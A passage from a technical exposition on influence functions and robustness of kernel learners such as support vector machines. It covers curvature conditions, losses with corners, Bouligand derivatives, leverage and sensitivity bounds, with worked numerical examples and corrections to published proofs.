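The solution is t = −1.067, which is 0.32 away from the ideal −1.386. The second derivative of the loss is −0.066 at the positive examples and 0.120 at the negative ones. Its average over all examples is 0.083, and the penalty adds 0.02, so S multiplies the bump by 0.103. Contamination with a positive label raises the height at a rate of 2.96, and a negative label lowers it at a rate of 0.74. Refitting with 1% contamination by a positive label raises the height by 0.030, as the derivative predicts.

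### How much negative curvature the penalty can absorb

Even the averaged curvature doesn't have to be non-negative, because the penalty contributes 2λ‖g‖² of its own. Write T for the part of S that comes from the data,

T = E_P[φ″(Y f_P(X)) Φ(X)⊗Φ(X)].

The lowest spectral value of T is the infimum of ⟨g, Tg⟩ over all g with norm 1, which in finite dimensions is the smallest eigenvalue. Since S is 2λ times the identity plus T, the curvature condition holds exactly when the lowest spectral value of T is greater than −2λ. If the condition holds and this value is −m, the norm of S⁻¹ is at most 1/(2λ − m), so S⁻¹ can exist and still have a very large norm.

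This condition almost always holds at a true minimiser. If the lowest spectral value were below −2λ, a small step in some direction would reduce the regularised risk, so f_P would not be a minimiser. The condition can fail at a minimiser only if the negative curvature of the data term exactly cancels the penalty's curvature in some direction.

When the negative curvature of the loss exactly cancels the curvature of the penalty, the derivative does not exist, even if the minimiser is unique. An example for regression is the Welsch loss, L(y, t) = 1 − exp(−(y − t)²/2), which is redescending. Its second derivative is lowest at residuals of ±√3, where it is −2e^(−1.5), or −0.446. With the constant kernel k(x, x′) = 1, the learner fits a single number t with penalty λt². Suppose half of the outputs are √3 and the other half −√3. With λ = e^(−1.5) = 0.223, the regularised risk is strictly convex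 and its only minimum is at t = 0, but its curvature there is zero. Contaminating the distribution with a fraction ε of outputs at √3 moves the fit to approximately the cube root of √3·ε. For ε = 0.001 that is 0.12, or 120 times ε, and for ε = 0.000001 it is 12,000 times ε. The difference quotient grows without limit as ε shrinks, so there is no influence function.

A large enough λ rules out such cases. The second derivative of (1 + eᵛ)⁻² has a minimum of −0.1202, at a margin of −1.85. With a Gaussian kernel, g(x)² ≤ ‖g‖² at every input, so the lowest spectral value of T is at least −0.1202 for any data and any function f. If λ is greater than 0.0601, the penalty more than offsets this negative curvature at every f, so the regularised risk is strictly convex although the loss is not. It then has one minimum and no other stationary points, and the influence function exists for every distribution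 and every contaminating point. With Li and Bradic's factor of 4 in the loss, the threshold is 0.24.

The same reasoning extends to losses that Lemma 4 excludes, such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + eᵛ). Without a penalty, its expected value keeps falling as the prediction goes to plus or minus infinity, so there is no F\* to be close to. But the loss's second derivative never goes below −0.0962, so any λ above 0.0481 is enough with a Gaussian kernel.

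The guarantee limits how confident predictions can be. With λ = 0.0601 and the loss (1 + eᵛ)⁻², no prediction can exceed 0.94 in absolute value, whatever the data. The fitted probability of a label therefore can't exceed 72%, even if every training example carries that label. Anyone who wants more confident predictions has to use a smaller λ and then check the curvature at the particular fit.

### Checking a trained model

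Theorem 3 does not directly help with that check, because its hypotheses are about a population. In a typical training sample no two inputs are the same, so each input has one label. Under the empirical distribution P_n, the probability of the label +1 at a training input is therefore either 0 or 1, and no δ > 0 satisfies the theorem's condition. The ideal classifier F\* does not exist either, because if the only label at an input is +1, a higher prediction always reduces the loss there, and F\* would have to be infinite.

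The spectral condition, by contrast, can be computed on any sample. Let W be the diagonal matrix of the values φ″(y_i f(x_i)), and let K^½ be the symmetric square root of the Gram matrix. The data part of S has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K^½WK^½/n. In all directions of H orthogonal to the training bumps, S is just 2λ times the identity. The curvature condition therefore holds exactly when

smallest eigenvalue of K^½WK^½ > −2λn.

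For the loss (1 + eᵛ)⁻², a training example counts against the condition only if its margin is below −ln 2, which means that the model gives odds of more than 2 to 1 against its label. If there are no such examples, W has no negative entries and the condition holds at once. If there are m of them and the kernel is Gaussian, the smallest eigenvalue is at least −0.1202m. Counting is then enough to show that the condition holds whenever

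m/n < 16.6λ.

With λ = 0.01, a model passes if fewer than 16.6% of its training examples have margins below −ln 2. This bound allows for the worst case, in which all m examples sit at the same input and nothing offsets them. If the m examples are far enough apart that the kernel between any two is nearly zero, the bound on the eigenvalue improves to roughly −0.1202, and with 1,000 training examples a λ of 0.0001 is enough.

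The worst case is also unlikely because an example with a negative margin usually has well-fitted neighbours, whose positive curvature offsets its negative curvature in much the same directions of H. By the representer theorem, a training example always pushes the prediction at its own input towards its own label, so its margin can be negative only if neighbours with the opposite label push the prediction the other way.

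The ten-example case shows both this offset and the gap between the theorem and the sample. If we spread the ten inputs slightly, so that no two coincide but each is within 0.01 of x₀, the class probabilities at the training inputs jump from 0.2 to 0 or 1, and Theorem 3 no longer applies. The fit and its influence function hardly change. Two of the ten examples still have margins below −ln 2, which is too many for the counting rule at λ = 0.01. But the full matrix has one eigenvalue near 0.83 and nine that are practically zero, all far above the threshold of −0.2.

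If the smallest eigenvalue turns out to be below −2λn, the trained function is not a local minimum. The optimiser has stopped early or come to rest at a saddle point. Software can still solve the linear system for S⁻¹ in this situation, and it will return numbers without any warning, but they are not the derivative of a minimiser. The gradient of the objective needs checking as well, since the formula assumes that it is zero. (Trained neural networks often fail both checks.)

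The population result is still indirectly useful. Suppose that f_P is the only global minimiser for the population and satisfies the curvature condition. As the sample grows, the fit to the sample converges to f_P, and its curvature operator converges to S. The eigenvalue check then succeeds with probability approaching 1, even though no sample satisfies the hypotheses of Theorem 3. This argument requires f_P to be the only global minimiser, which no condition on the curvature can guarantee.

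### When the minimiser jumps

The implicit function theorem gives only the stationary point that starts at f_P and moves smoothly with ε. Christmann and Steinwart use convexity both to show that this point minimises the contaminated objective and to invert S. Li and Bradic overlook the first use in their proof. They write that the earlier theorem for classifiers needs convexity only for the inequality for the averaged curvature. Later in the proof they assume a single global minimum, which is not among the hypotheses of Theorem 3.

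The omission matters because the smoothly moving stationary point can stop being the global minimum. An example uses the Welsch loss and the constant kernel again, now with λ = 0.001 and 101 training examples, of which 51 have output +5 and 50 have output −5. The objective has a local minimum near each of these outputs. The one near +5 is lower because it fits one more example, so the fitted value is 4.980. The curvature there is 0.507, and almost all of it comes from the 51 examples at +5. The examples at −5 are fitted so badly that their losses have almost no slope or curvature.

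Changing the output of one example from +5 to −5 moves a weight of 1/101 from one point to the other. The derivative for this move is −0.039, so the predicted fall in the fitted value is 0.0004. The fitted value actually goes from 4.980 to −4.980, because the majority of the outputs are now at −5 and the minimum near −5 has become the lower one.

The derivative is calculated correctly, and the local minimum near +5 moves by 0.0004, as predicted. Hampel's limit is also correct for the original sample. If we add mass ε at −5, the global minimum stays near +5 as long as ε is less than 1/102, and the fit falls smoothly at a rate of about 0.02. At ε = 1/102 the two groups have equal mass. This is the mass of one additional example in a sample of 102, so the derivative is valid only for additions smaller than a whole example. Removing one of the 51 examples at +5 also produces an exact tie.

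At a tie there are two global minimisers, and the fitted value is undefined until someone chooses between them. If the choice is 4.980, contamination at −5 with any weight ε > 0 makes the other minimum strictly lower, and the fit moves by −9.96. Dividing that change by ε gives a quantity that goes to minus infinity as ε goes to zero. The other choice has the same problem for contamination at +5, so neither choice gives an influence function at every point. An eigenvalue check would not reveal the problem, because the curvature is about 0.50 at both minima.

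Positive curvature is not evidence that the optimiser has found the better minimum. In this example there is a third local minimum within 0.001 of zero, where the fit misses all 101 outputs by about 5. Each of the 101 losses has slightly negative curvature there, and only the penalty makes the total curvature positive, at 0.0019. The spectral condition holds, yet the objective is about 1.00, compared with 0.52 at the best fit. Increasing λ until the objective is convex does not restore the good fit, because that takes a λ of about 0.113, and the minimum near zero is already the lowest of the three once λ is above about 0.022.

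For classification, the theorem holds if we also assume that f_P is the only global minimiser. Comparing any minimiser with the zero function shows that its norm is at most the square root of φ(0)/λ, for P and for every contaminated version of P. Over functions within this bound, the loss is at most some finite B, so contamination by ε changes the objective by at most εB. As ε goes to zero, the value of the original objective at the minimisers for the contaminated data therefore approaches its minimum.

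It remains to show that the global minimisers also approach f_P as ε goes to 0. Any bounded sequence in H has a weakly convergent subsequence, along which the predictions converge at every input and so the average loss converges too. If the objective values approach the minimum, the limit must be a minimiser, and hence f_P, and the norms must converge to the norm of f_P. Weak convergence together with convergence of the norms gives convergence in H. So for small ε, every global minimiser lies in the neighbourhood where, by the implicit function theorem, there is only one stationary point, and the influence function exists with the usual formula. This argument holds for any non-negative margin loss with two continuous derivatives and any bounded, continuous kernel, as long as the curvature condition holds at f_P.

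Under the hypotheses of Theorem 3, the regularised risk is strictly convex on the set of functions within r of F\*, so it cannot have two minimisers there. A second minimiser would have to be further than r from F\* at some input, and the hypotheses do not rule that out. In practice, the curvature at one fit is not enough to verify that the minimiser is unique. A λ above the convexity threshold proves uniqueness, while restarting the optimiser from many different functions can only make it more plausible.

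Kim and Scott (2011), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation*, handle the problem more openly. They estimate a probability density by a function in an RKHS, using losses that include Hampel's redescending loss, and derive an influence function for the estimate. In their theorems, they explicitly assume that the minimiser for the contaminated data converges to the original minimiser. They add that this holds when the objective is strictly convex, but their conditions for strict convexity require a convex loss, so for Hampel's loss the convergence remains an assumption. For the fitting algorithm, they prove in general only that the iterates approach the set of stationary points. In their experiments with Hampel's loss, they start the algorithm from the estimate for the absolute-value loss, which is convex.

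The meaning of "the effect of one example" can depend on where the optimiser starts. Suppose one output in the sample of 101 changes from +5 to −5, and we refit by gradient descent with small steps. If we start from the old fit, the result is again 4.980 to three decimals, and the derivative is accurate. If we start from zero, the optimiser stays near zero. If we start from the median of the outputs, which is the fit for the absolute-value loss without a penalty, the optimiser ends at −4.980, because the median has moved from +5 to −5. The influence function describes refitting from the old fit.

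## Losses with corners

The smooth theorem does not cover standard support vector machines because their losses have corners. For classification they use the hinge loss, φ(v) = max(0, 1 − v), which decreases linearly until the margin v reaches 1 and is zero after that. Support vector regression uses the ε-insensitive loss, max(|y − t| − d, 0), which is zero for errors smaller than d (usually written ε). The pinball loss is used to estimate the τ-quantile of the output at each input, such as the median (τ = 0.5) or the 90th percentile (τ = 0.9). It equals τ times the size of the error when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ times the size of the error when it is too high.

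For all three losses, L″ is zero except at the corners, where it does not exist. With a bounded kernel the fit still exists and is unique, as Christmann and Hable (2010) recall in *Support Vector Machines for Additive Models*. The difficulty is with S, which depends on L″. If we ignore the corners and set L″ to zero, S is 2λ times the identity, and the upweighting derivative becomes −L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x)/(2λ). This is a bump at x whose height does not reflect how the other examples constrain the fit.

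### A derivative that allows corners

The function |t| has no derivative at zero, but it does have a slope in each direction, since it rises at rate 1 whichever way t moves. The Bouligand derivative records such slopes. A function T has Bouligand derivative D at a point p if

T(p + h) = T(p) + D(h) + an error that is small compared with ‖h‖,

where D is positively homogeneous, meaning that D(αh) = αD(h) for every α ≥ 0. An ordinary derivative must also be linear, so that reversing h reverses the sign of D(h). For |t| at zero, D(h) = |h|, which is positively homogeneous but not linear.

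Christmann and Van Messem (2008), in *Bouligand Derivatives and Robustness of Support Vector Machines for Regression*, apply this idea to the kernel learner. Their Bouligand influence function, BIF(Q; P), is the element of H for which

f_{(1−ε)P+εQ} = f_P + ε·BIF(Q; P) + an error that is small compared with ε, as ε falls to 0.

Here Q can be any distribution. Christmann and Van Messem show that if Q is a point mass δ_z and the Bouligand influence function exists, then Hampel's influence function exists too and the two are equal. The converse also holds, because both definitions measure how the fit changes along one fixed direction with ε positive. The real advantage of the Bouligand version is that it provides a method of proof, since Bouligand derivatives obey a chain rule and have their own implicit function theorem, which Stephen Robinson published in 1991. Christmann and Van Messem also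 present positive homogeneity as an advantage over Hampel's version, but every one-sided derivative of this kind has that property.

The existence theorem uses the same function G as the smooth proof. It assumes that the loss is convex, that its first and second Bouligand derivatives are bounded, that the kernel is bounded and continuous, and that |Y| has a finite mean under both P and Q. It also requires λ to exceed a multiple of the bound on the second derivative, which reduces to λ > 0 for the pinball and ε-insensitive losses. The most demanding hypothesis is that, for any two functions f₁ and f₂ near f_P and any small ε, the linear approximation to G approximates G(ε, f₁) − G(ε, f₂) with an error that is small compared with ‖f₁ − f₂‖. Under these hypotheses, the Bouligand influence function exists and is given by the smooth formula, with Bouligand derivatives replacing L′ and L″ and an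 average over Q replacing the term for the single point z. *A review on consistency and robustness properties of support vector machines* uses shifted losses to extend the result to outputs with heavy tails, such as those with Cauchy errors.

For the pinball loss, S is 2λ times the identity, and the average slope at an input x is P(Y ≤ f_P(x) | x) − τ. The formula becomes

BIF(Q; P) = (1/2λ) E_P[(P(Y ≤ f_P(X) | X) − τ)Φ(X)] − (1/2λ) E_Q[(Q(Y ≤ f_P(X) | X) − τ)Φ(X)].

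The first integral, which Christmann and Van Messem expect to be small, equals −2λf_P by the equation for the fit, so it contributes −f_P after division by 2λ. The formula then gives −f_P + τΦ(x)/(2λ) for a single point z = (x, y) at any distance above the fitted curve, and −f_P − (1 − τ)Φ(x)/(2λ) for one at any distance below it.

### Probability near the corner

To satisfy the demanding hypothesis for the pinball and ε-insensitive losses, Christmann and Van Messem limit how much probability lies near a corner. For t near f_P(x) and short lengths a, they require

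P(Y ∈ [t, t + a] | x) ≤ c·a^(1+ξ), with ξ > 0,

and the same for Q. This excludes far more than it seems to. An ordinary density puts probability roughly proportional to a on a short interval, whereas here the probability must shrink faster than a. Cut any interval near f_P(x) into N equal pieces and add up the bounds. The total is proportional to N^(−ξ), which goes to zero as N grows, so the interval has probability zero. As printed, the condition applies at every distance from f_P(x), and no distribution can satisfy it. The proof needs it only close to the corners, where it amounts to saying that there are no outputs there at all.

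The Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear beyond a cutoff, requires a much weaker condition. Its slope is continuous and only its second derivative L″ jumps, so it is enough that no residual has positive probability of lying exactly at the cutoff.

If the outputs have a density at the loss's corner, the influence function itself changes, as well as the proof. Suppose every input is x₀, the outputs are uniform between 0 and 4, and the learner estimates the median (τ = 0.5) with a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.125. The fitted function is a bump whose height t satisfies t/4 − 0.5 + 0.25t = 0, so t = 1. For contamination at an output of 3, the formula with S = 2λ gives the height's rate of change as −1 + 0.5/0.25 = 1. But refitting with 1% contamination raises the height by only 0.005, a rate of 0.5.

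The missing factor of 2 is curvature. Although each output's loss has L″ = 0 almost everywhere, the average slope, P(Y ≤ t) − τ, increases smoothly with t at a rate equal to the density of the outputs at t. This density is 0.25, so S multiplies the bump by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. In general, if p(· | x) is the density of the output at input x, and it is bounded and continuous, the right operator for the pinball loss is

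S = 2λ·identity + E_P[p(f_P(X) | X) Φ(X)⊗Φ(X)].

The smooth proof then works for every z that is not exactly on the fitted curve.

Averaging has the same effect on the hinge loss. *A Bahadur Representation of the Linear Support Vector Machine* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2008) shows that the Hessian of the average hinge loss for a linear classifier depends on the density of the data exactly on the margin, where yf(x) = 1. A training sample has no density, so Koo, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating this Hessian by counting examples near the margin with a narrow smooth window, though they say the estimate needs further study.

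### A support vector machine with four examples

On a sample, the fit usually places several examples exactly on a corner, so the existence theorem does not cover it, but the influence function still exists. Karasuyama, Harada and colleagues (2010), in *Multi-parametric Solution-path Algorithm for Instance-weighted Support Vector Machines*, give each example its own weight C_i. In the present scaling, C_i is the example's weight in the average loss divided by 2λ, which is normally 1/(2λn). Without the constant term, which they also fit, the solution is f(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x_i, x). An example with margin above 1 has α_i = 0, and one with margin below 1 has α_i = C_i. An example with margin exactly 1 can have any α_i between 0 and C_i.

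As long as no example moves from one of these groups to another, the coefficients are linear functions of the weights. The fit is therefore piecewise linear in the weights and has a one-sided derivative in every direction. Between breakpoints, f stays fixed at the inputs of the examples on the margin. The derivative is then the bump we get by setting L″ = 0, minus the combination of bumps at the margin examples that makes the result zero at their inputs. Infinite curvature at those examples would have the same effect.

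Suppose four training inputs, −5, −1, 0.5 and 4, have labels −1, −1, +1 and +1. With the linear kernel k(x, x′) = xx′, the fitted function is a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, with squared norm w². For λ = 0.125 the solution is w = 1, and the margins are 5, 1, 0.5 and 4. The slope of the penalty is then 2λw = 0.25, so the slopes of the losses must add up to −0.25. The example at 0.5 contributes −0.5/4 = −0.125, and the example at −1 contributes the other −0.125, half its maximum.

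Removing either of the two examples outside the margin, at −5 and 4, changes nothing, because their losses are flat around the fit. The example at −1 is on the margin, and its upweighting derivative is also zero in both directions, but removing it halves w. Removing up to half of its weight has no effect, because the remaining weight can still contribute −0.125. Beyond that point, w falls linearly to 0.5 as the rest of the weight is removed.

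The example at 0.5 is inside the margin. Setting L″ = 0 gives it an upweighting derivative of 2 and predicts that removing it will lower w by 0.5. But w stays at 1, because the example at −1 can fully compensate for the removal.

The two one-sided derivatives of a margin example differ only at a breakpoint. If λ is 0.1875, w is still 1, but the example at −1 must now contribute its maximum. Changing its weight by h changes w by 0 if h is positive and by 2.67h if h is negative, so the response is positively homogeneous but not linear. Here the derivative from below exactly predicts the effect of removing the example, which lowers w from 1 to 0.33. In this data set, a small change in λ is enough to move the example off the breakpoint.

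Most software fixes C rather than λ. Deleting a row of data without changing C does not change the balance between the penalty and each remaining example, so it is removal in the sense used here.

### Smoothing the corner

A practical remedy is to round the corner and apply the smooth formula. For the hinge loss, the softplus version is

a·log(1 + e^((1−v)/a)),

where a > 0 sets the scale of the smoothing. The log-cosh loss, a·log cosh((y − t)/a), does the same for the absolute error. The smoothed pinball loss is τ(y − t) + a·log(1 + e^(−(y−t)/a)). Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, use both of these regression losses.

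In *On Inference for the Support Vector Machine*, Rybak, Battey and Zhou (2025) round the corner of the hinge loss by averaging the loss over a window of width h, which keeps it convex. The softplus version is a special case. They contrast this with an older method that multiplies the straight part of the loss by a smooth step. The resulting loss is not convex, so S is no longer automatically bounded below.

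The softplus hinge differs from the original by at most a·log 2, so a small a gives nearly the same fit. But its slope still rises from −1 to 0 around v = 1, so the area under its second derivative, L″, is always 1. As a shrinks, L″ becomes a spike of height 1/(4a) whose width is a few times a. The influence function treats the curvature as constant, so it is reliable only while the margins of examples near the corner move by less than about a.

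The table shows this for the example at −1, with λ = 0.125.

| Smoothing scale a | Fitted w | Predicted drop on removal | Drop after refitting with the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.038 | 0.213 | 0.191 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.143 | 0.499 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.019 | 0.500 |
| 0 (hinge loss) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With a = 1, the derivative predicts the effect of removal well, but the learner differs from the support vector machine. The examples at −5 and 4, which have no effect under the hinge loss, account for 23% of the total slope of the losses. With a = 0.01, the learner is almost exactly the support vector machine, but the derivative misses nearly all of the effect of removal.

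Rybak and colleagues find a similar trade-off in large samples. For a linear classifier with p input variables and n examples, they use a linear formula to approximate the difference between the coefficients fitted to a random sample and the ideal coefficients. Apart from constants, their bound on the formula's error is √(p/n)·h^(3/2) + (p/n)/√h, and the second term grows as h shrinks. The two terms are equal when h is (p/n)^(1/4), or about 0.18 for 10 variables and 10,000 examples.

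In 2017, Koh and Liang tested smoothing on a linear support vector machine that they had trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. They picked a test image that it misclassified. For each of the 100 most influential training images, they compared the predicted change in the loss on the test image with the actual change after removing that training image and retraining. Setting the second derivative to zero made the predictions much too large. They then kept the trained weights and used the softplus hinge only to compute the influence. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95 with a = 0.001 and 0.91 with a = 0.1.

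The four-example case suggests why such a small value of a can work. For the example inside the margin, setting L″ to zero predicts a drop of 0.5, smoothing with a = 0.01 predicts 0.019, and the true drop is zero. Smoothing does better here because the spike in L″ at the margin example adds resistance that setting L″ to zero leaves out. For the margin example itself, smoothing with a = 0.01 also predicts 0.019, but the true drop is 0.5. Koh and Liang's comparison may have missed underestimates like this. In their test with logistic regression, they selected training images by the size of the predicted influence. If they did so here too, they would have left out any image whose influence the formula badly underestimated.

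## Which training points can have large influence

In the influence function, only the term −L′(y, f_P(x))S⁻¹Φ(x) depends on the contaminating point z = (x, y). We call the number −L′(y, f_P(x)) the residual factor and the function S⁻¹Φ(x) the position factor. Christmann and Steinwart describe the residual factor as measuring how outlying z is in the y direction, and the position factor as measuring how outlying it is in the x direction.

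### Position: how much the other data resist

Here ‖k‖ is the largest value of √k(x, x), which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. For a convex loss, S⁻¹ has norm at most 1/(2λ), so the position factor has norm at most ‖k‖/(2λ), however far x is from the data. With a Gaussian kernel, the position factor also has norm at least 1/‖S‖, so the influence function is bounded over all z exactly when the slope of the loss is bounded. In ordinary linear regression, x itself takes the place of Φ(x), so a distant input can have unlimited influence even if the loss has a bounded slope.

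Below that ceiling, the position factor varies a great deal. Its value at x itself is ⟨Φ(x), S⁻¹Φ(x)⟩, the response of the prediction at x to a unit pull at x. For squared loss this is half the leverage score, a quantity that statisticians have long used to find important observations. Pauwels, Bach and Vert (2018), in *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions*, show that the score at x is the reciprocal of

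the minimum of E_P[f(X)²] + λ‖f‖² over all f in H with f(x) = 1.

If x is in a crowded region, a function that equals 1 at x must also be large at many data points, so the minimum is high and the score is low. In an empty region, the function can rise to 1 where there are no data, so only the penalty raises the minimum.

Pauwels and colleagues also work out how fast the score grows as λ goes to zero. With one input variable and a kernel whose functions have one square-integrable derivative, the score is proportional to 1/√(λp(x)), where p is the density of the inputs. An input in a region with a hundredth of the density therefore has ten times the score. If there are no data near x, the score grows like 1/λ, so reducing λ by a factor of 100 raises it 100-fold, compared with tenfold where there are data.

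### Residuals: four losses compared

The table compares four margin losses. The third column gives the size of the slope at a margin of −5. The fourth gives the slope for an example labelled −1 at an input where 99.9% of labels are +1, divided by the slope for an example at an input where both labels are equally common. Both slopes are evaluated at the ideal predictions for that loss. Li and Bradic give this ratio for the exponential loss, which AdaBoost uses, and for their own redescending loss.

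| Loss | φ(v) | Slope at margin −5 | Pull of the rare label | Influence as the margin goes to −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − v)² | 12 | 2.0 | Unbounded |
| Logistic | log(1 + e⁻ᵛ) | 0.99 | 2.0 | Bounded |
| Exponential | e⁻ᵛ | 148 | 32 | Unbounded |
| Redescending | (1 + eᵛ)⁻² | 0.013 | 0.008 | Falls back towards a constant |

Influence can be unbounded in regression, where an output can be any number. In classification, the labels are ±1 and the penalty limits the predictions, since ‖f_P‖ is at most √(φ(0)/λ). With a Gaussian kernel and λ = 0.01, every margin is at least −10 for the squared and exponential losses. The slope of the squared loss then never exceeds 22, but the slope of the exponential loss can reach about 22,000. So for a fixed λ and a bounded kernel, both losses have bounded influence in classification, but the bound for the exponential loss is too large to be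 useful. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, credit the proof for squared loss to Christmann and Steinwart.

The same limit applies to the redescending loss. At λ = 0.01, margins under this loss cannot fall below −5, so every training example has some effect on the fitted model.

### A bound that needs no derivative

The hinge, pinball and ε-insensitive losses have bounded slopes, but their corners complicate the influence function. Theorem 17 of Christmann and Steinwart avoids the difficulty by bounding the sensitivity curve, which compares two actual fits. Suppose the loss is convex, depends only on y − t, and is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant |L|₁ in size. If the kernel is bounded and continuous, then for every data set and every added point z,

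‖SC_n(z)‖ ≤ 2λ⁻¹‖k‖|L|₁.

The proof compares the equations for two fits, f_P and f_Q. Let h be the slope of the loss at f_P and h_Q its slope at f_Q, with a subgradient at any corner. Then 2λf_P = −E_P[hΦ] and 2λf_Q = −E_Q[h_QΦ]. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

2λ(f_Q − f_P) = (E_P[hΦ] − E_Q[hΦ]) − E_Q[(h_Q − h)Φ].

Now take the inner product of both sides with f_Q − f_P. The last term becomes −E_Q[(h_Q − h)(f_Q − f_P)], which is never positive, because the slope of a convex loss rises with the prediction. Dropping it and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality leaves

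‖f_Q − f_P‖ ≤ ‖E_P[hΦ] − E_Q[hΦ]‖/(2λ).

If Q adds one point to n − 1 others, the right-hand side is at most ‖k‖|L|₁/(λn). Multiplying by n gives a bound on the sensitivity curve that is half the published one. (Christmann and Steinwart discard a term that this version keeps.)

The bound on predictions has one more factor of ‖k‖, as *Quantitative Robustness of Localized Support Vector Machines* notes for the influence function. With a Gaussian kernel and |L|₁ = 1, adding one example therefore changes any prediction by at most 1/(λn).

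The bound ignores how much the other data limit the change in the fit, so it can be far above the true value. In the earlier logistic example, with seven positive and three negative labels at one input and λ = 0.05, the published bound is 40 and the improved bound is 20, while the larger of the two contamination rates is 2.12.

The guarantees are weaker for losses with unbounded slopes. Theorem 16 covers every convex loss of type (a, p), with or without corners, but its bound on the difference quotient includes a(y), which is y² for squared loss. The first part of Theorem 17 improves this to |y|^(p−1) for losses that depend only on y − t. For squared loss, the bound then grows in proportion to |y|, which matches the formula for the influence function.

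### What remains when the loss ignores a point

None of this covers redescending losses, because the proof uses convexity. In their Theorem 3, Li and Bradic bound the influence function itself. Write g for the influence function and φ′ for the slope of the loss at z. The equation Sg = −2λf_P − L′(y, f_P(x))Φ(x) holds as before, and its inner product with g is

2λ‖g‖² + E_P[φ″(Y f_P(X))g(X)²] = −2λ⟨f_P, g⟩ − L′(y, f_P(x))g(x).

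Under the theorem's hypotheses the averaged curvature is non-negative, so removing the expectation can only make the left-hand side smaller. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to ⟨f_P, g⟩ gives

2λ‖g‖² ≤ 2λ‖f_P‖‖g‖ + |φ′||g(x)|.

Let C = φ(0). Since ‖f_P‖ ≤ √(C/λ), the first term on the right is at most 2√(λC)‖g‖. By the reproducing property, |g(x)| ≤ √k(x, x)‖g‖ ≤ M‖g‖, where M is the largest value of √k(x, x). Dividing by 2λ‖g‖ gives

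‖g‖ ≤ √(C/λ) + M|φ′|/(2λ).

Li and Bradic write k(x, x) in the step for |g(x)|, but the inequality gives √k(x, x). Both are 1 for a Gaussian kernel, but the printed step is false if k(x, x) is less than 1. At the end of the proof, they also say that the bound is of order λ^(−1/2) for small λ and λ⁻¹ for large λ. For a fixed nonzero φ′ these orders should be swapped, because λ⁻¹ is the larger of the two when λ is small. The influence function itself falls like 1/λ for large λ if the slope is bounded, since 2λf_P = −E_P[L′Φ] then limits ‖f_P‖ to a constant divided by λ. The proof does not show this because it uses the weaker bound √(C/λ).

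The second term of the bound is zero when φ′ = 0, but the first is not, because it comes from the shrinkage term. Adding a point with φ′ = 0 still reduces the weight on the other points, which acts like a larger λ.

In the earlier case with two positive and eight negative labels and λ = 0.01, contamination with a positive label raised the fitted height at a rate of 2.96. Li and Bradic's bound for that point is 5 + 14.2 = 19.2. Contamination with a point where φ′ = 0 would still move the height towards zero, at a rate of 0.21, but upweighting it would have no effect.

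### One bad output, then a few distant inputs

Christmann and Steinwart illustrate both factors with the simulated data described at the start, whose outputs scatter around the line y = x. They set λ = 0.05, and their ε-insensitive loss ignores errors below 0.1. With a Gaussian kernel of γ = 0.1, this loss and squared loss give almost the same curve on the clean data.

They then move one data point to (−2, 100). The squared-loss curve changes much more than the ε-insensitive one, and we can use the formulas to estimate by how much. Suppose the moved point is the one already at x = −2, so that its output rises by about 102. Under squared loss, the prediction at −2 changes by 2.9% of any change in that output, so it rises by about 3. Under the ε-insensitive loss, the prediction changes by at most 1/(λn), or 0.20, at every input, however far the output moves. This bound follows from the argument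 behind Theorem 17.

For the position factor, they add one, two and then three copies of the point (100, 0). With a linear kernel, the number of copies strongly affects the fit even though the loss is the same. Each example pulls on the line's slope with a strength of at most |x|, and these limits add up to 255 for the original 101 inputs. Three copies at x = 100 pull with a combined strength of 300 until the line passes within 0.1 of them, so the slope falls from about 1 to at most 0.001. With the Gaussian kernel, the copies hardly affect the curve over the original data because the similarity between inputs at 5 and 100 is practically zero.

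At x = 100, the Gaussian prediction is practically 0 before anything is added, because no bump reaches that far, whereas the line y = x gives 100. If we add one example at (100, 100), its coefficient cannot exceed 1/(2λn), so the prediction there rises only to 0.098. The bound on the influence function limits the example's effect, as intended, but the prediction is still wrong by almost 100.

Reducing λ to 0.00005 has the opposite effect. The limit on the coefficient is now 98, so one example at (100, 100) raises the prediction to 98, and one at (100, −100) would lower it to −98. In a crowded region, nearby examples would limit the effect of a false output. There are none at x = 100, so we can only choose whether to rely on the penalty or on a single example. Christmann and Steinwart conclude that we should not expect robust predictions where there are few or no training data. They illustrate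 this by adding both (100, 0) and (100, 100), since no function can fit both.

### The roles of λ and kernel width

Under squared loss, changing an example's output changes the prediction at its own input by a fixed fraction of that change, which makes settings easy to compare. The table gives this fraction for the example at x = −2 and for a single added example at x = 100.

| Setting | Example at x = −2 | Lone example at x = 100 |
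|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.05, γ = 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.16 |
| λ = 0.00005, γ = 0.1 | about 0.06 | 0.995 |
| λ = 0.05, γ = 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Making λ a thousand times smaller roughly doubles the share for an example among the data, but the lone example then almost entirely determines its own prediction. A larger λ also has a drawback, because it makes the model fit the data less closely, so ordinary examples have larger residuals and hence larger residual factors.

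Changing γ from 0.1 to 10 makes the kernel ten times narrower. Each example then has fewer neighbours to counteract it, and its share rises almost fourfold. Its influence also becomes more local, because the similarity at a distance of one unit drops from 0.90 to 0.00005. A very wide kernel has the opposite effect. Christmann and Steinwart use γ = 0.00001 as one of their settings for the pair at x = 100. Inputs at 0 and 100 then have a similarity of 0.90, so the added points affect the whole curve.

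Accurate learning from more and more data requires λ to shrink, but the largest possible effect of one example can still vanish. For Lipschitz losses, Christmann and Steinwart prove that the average loss converges to the best possible value if λ goes to zero while λ²n goes to infinity. Then λn also goes to infinity, so the largest possible effect, which is proportional to 1/(λn), goes to zero.

### Many bad points

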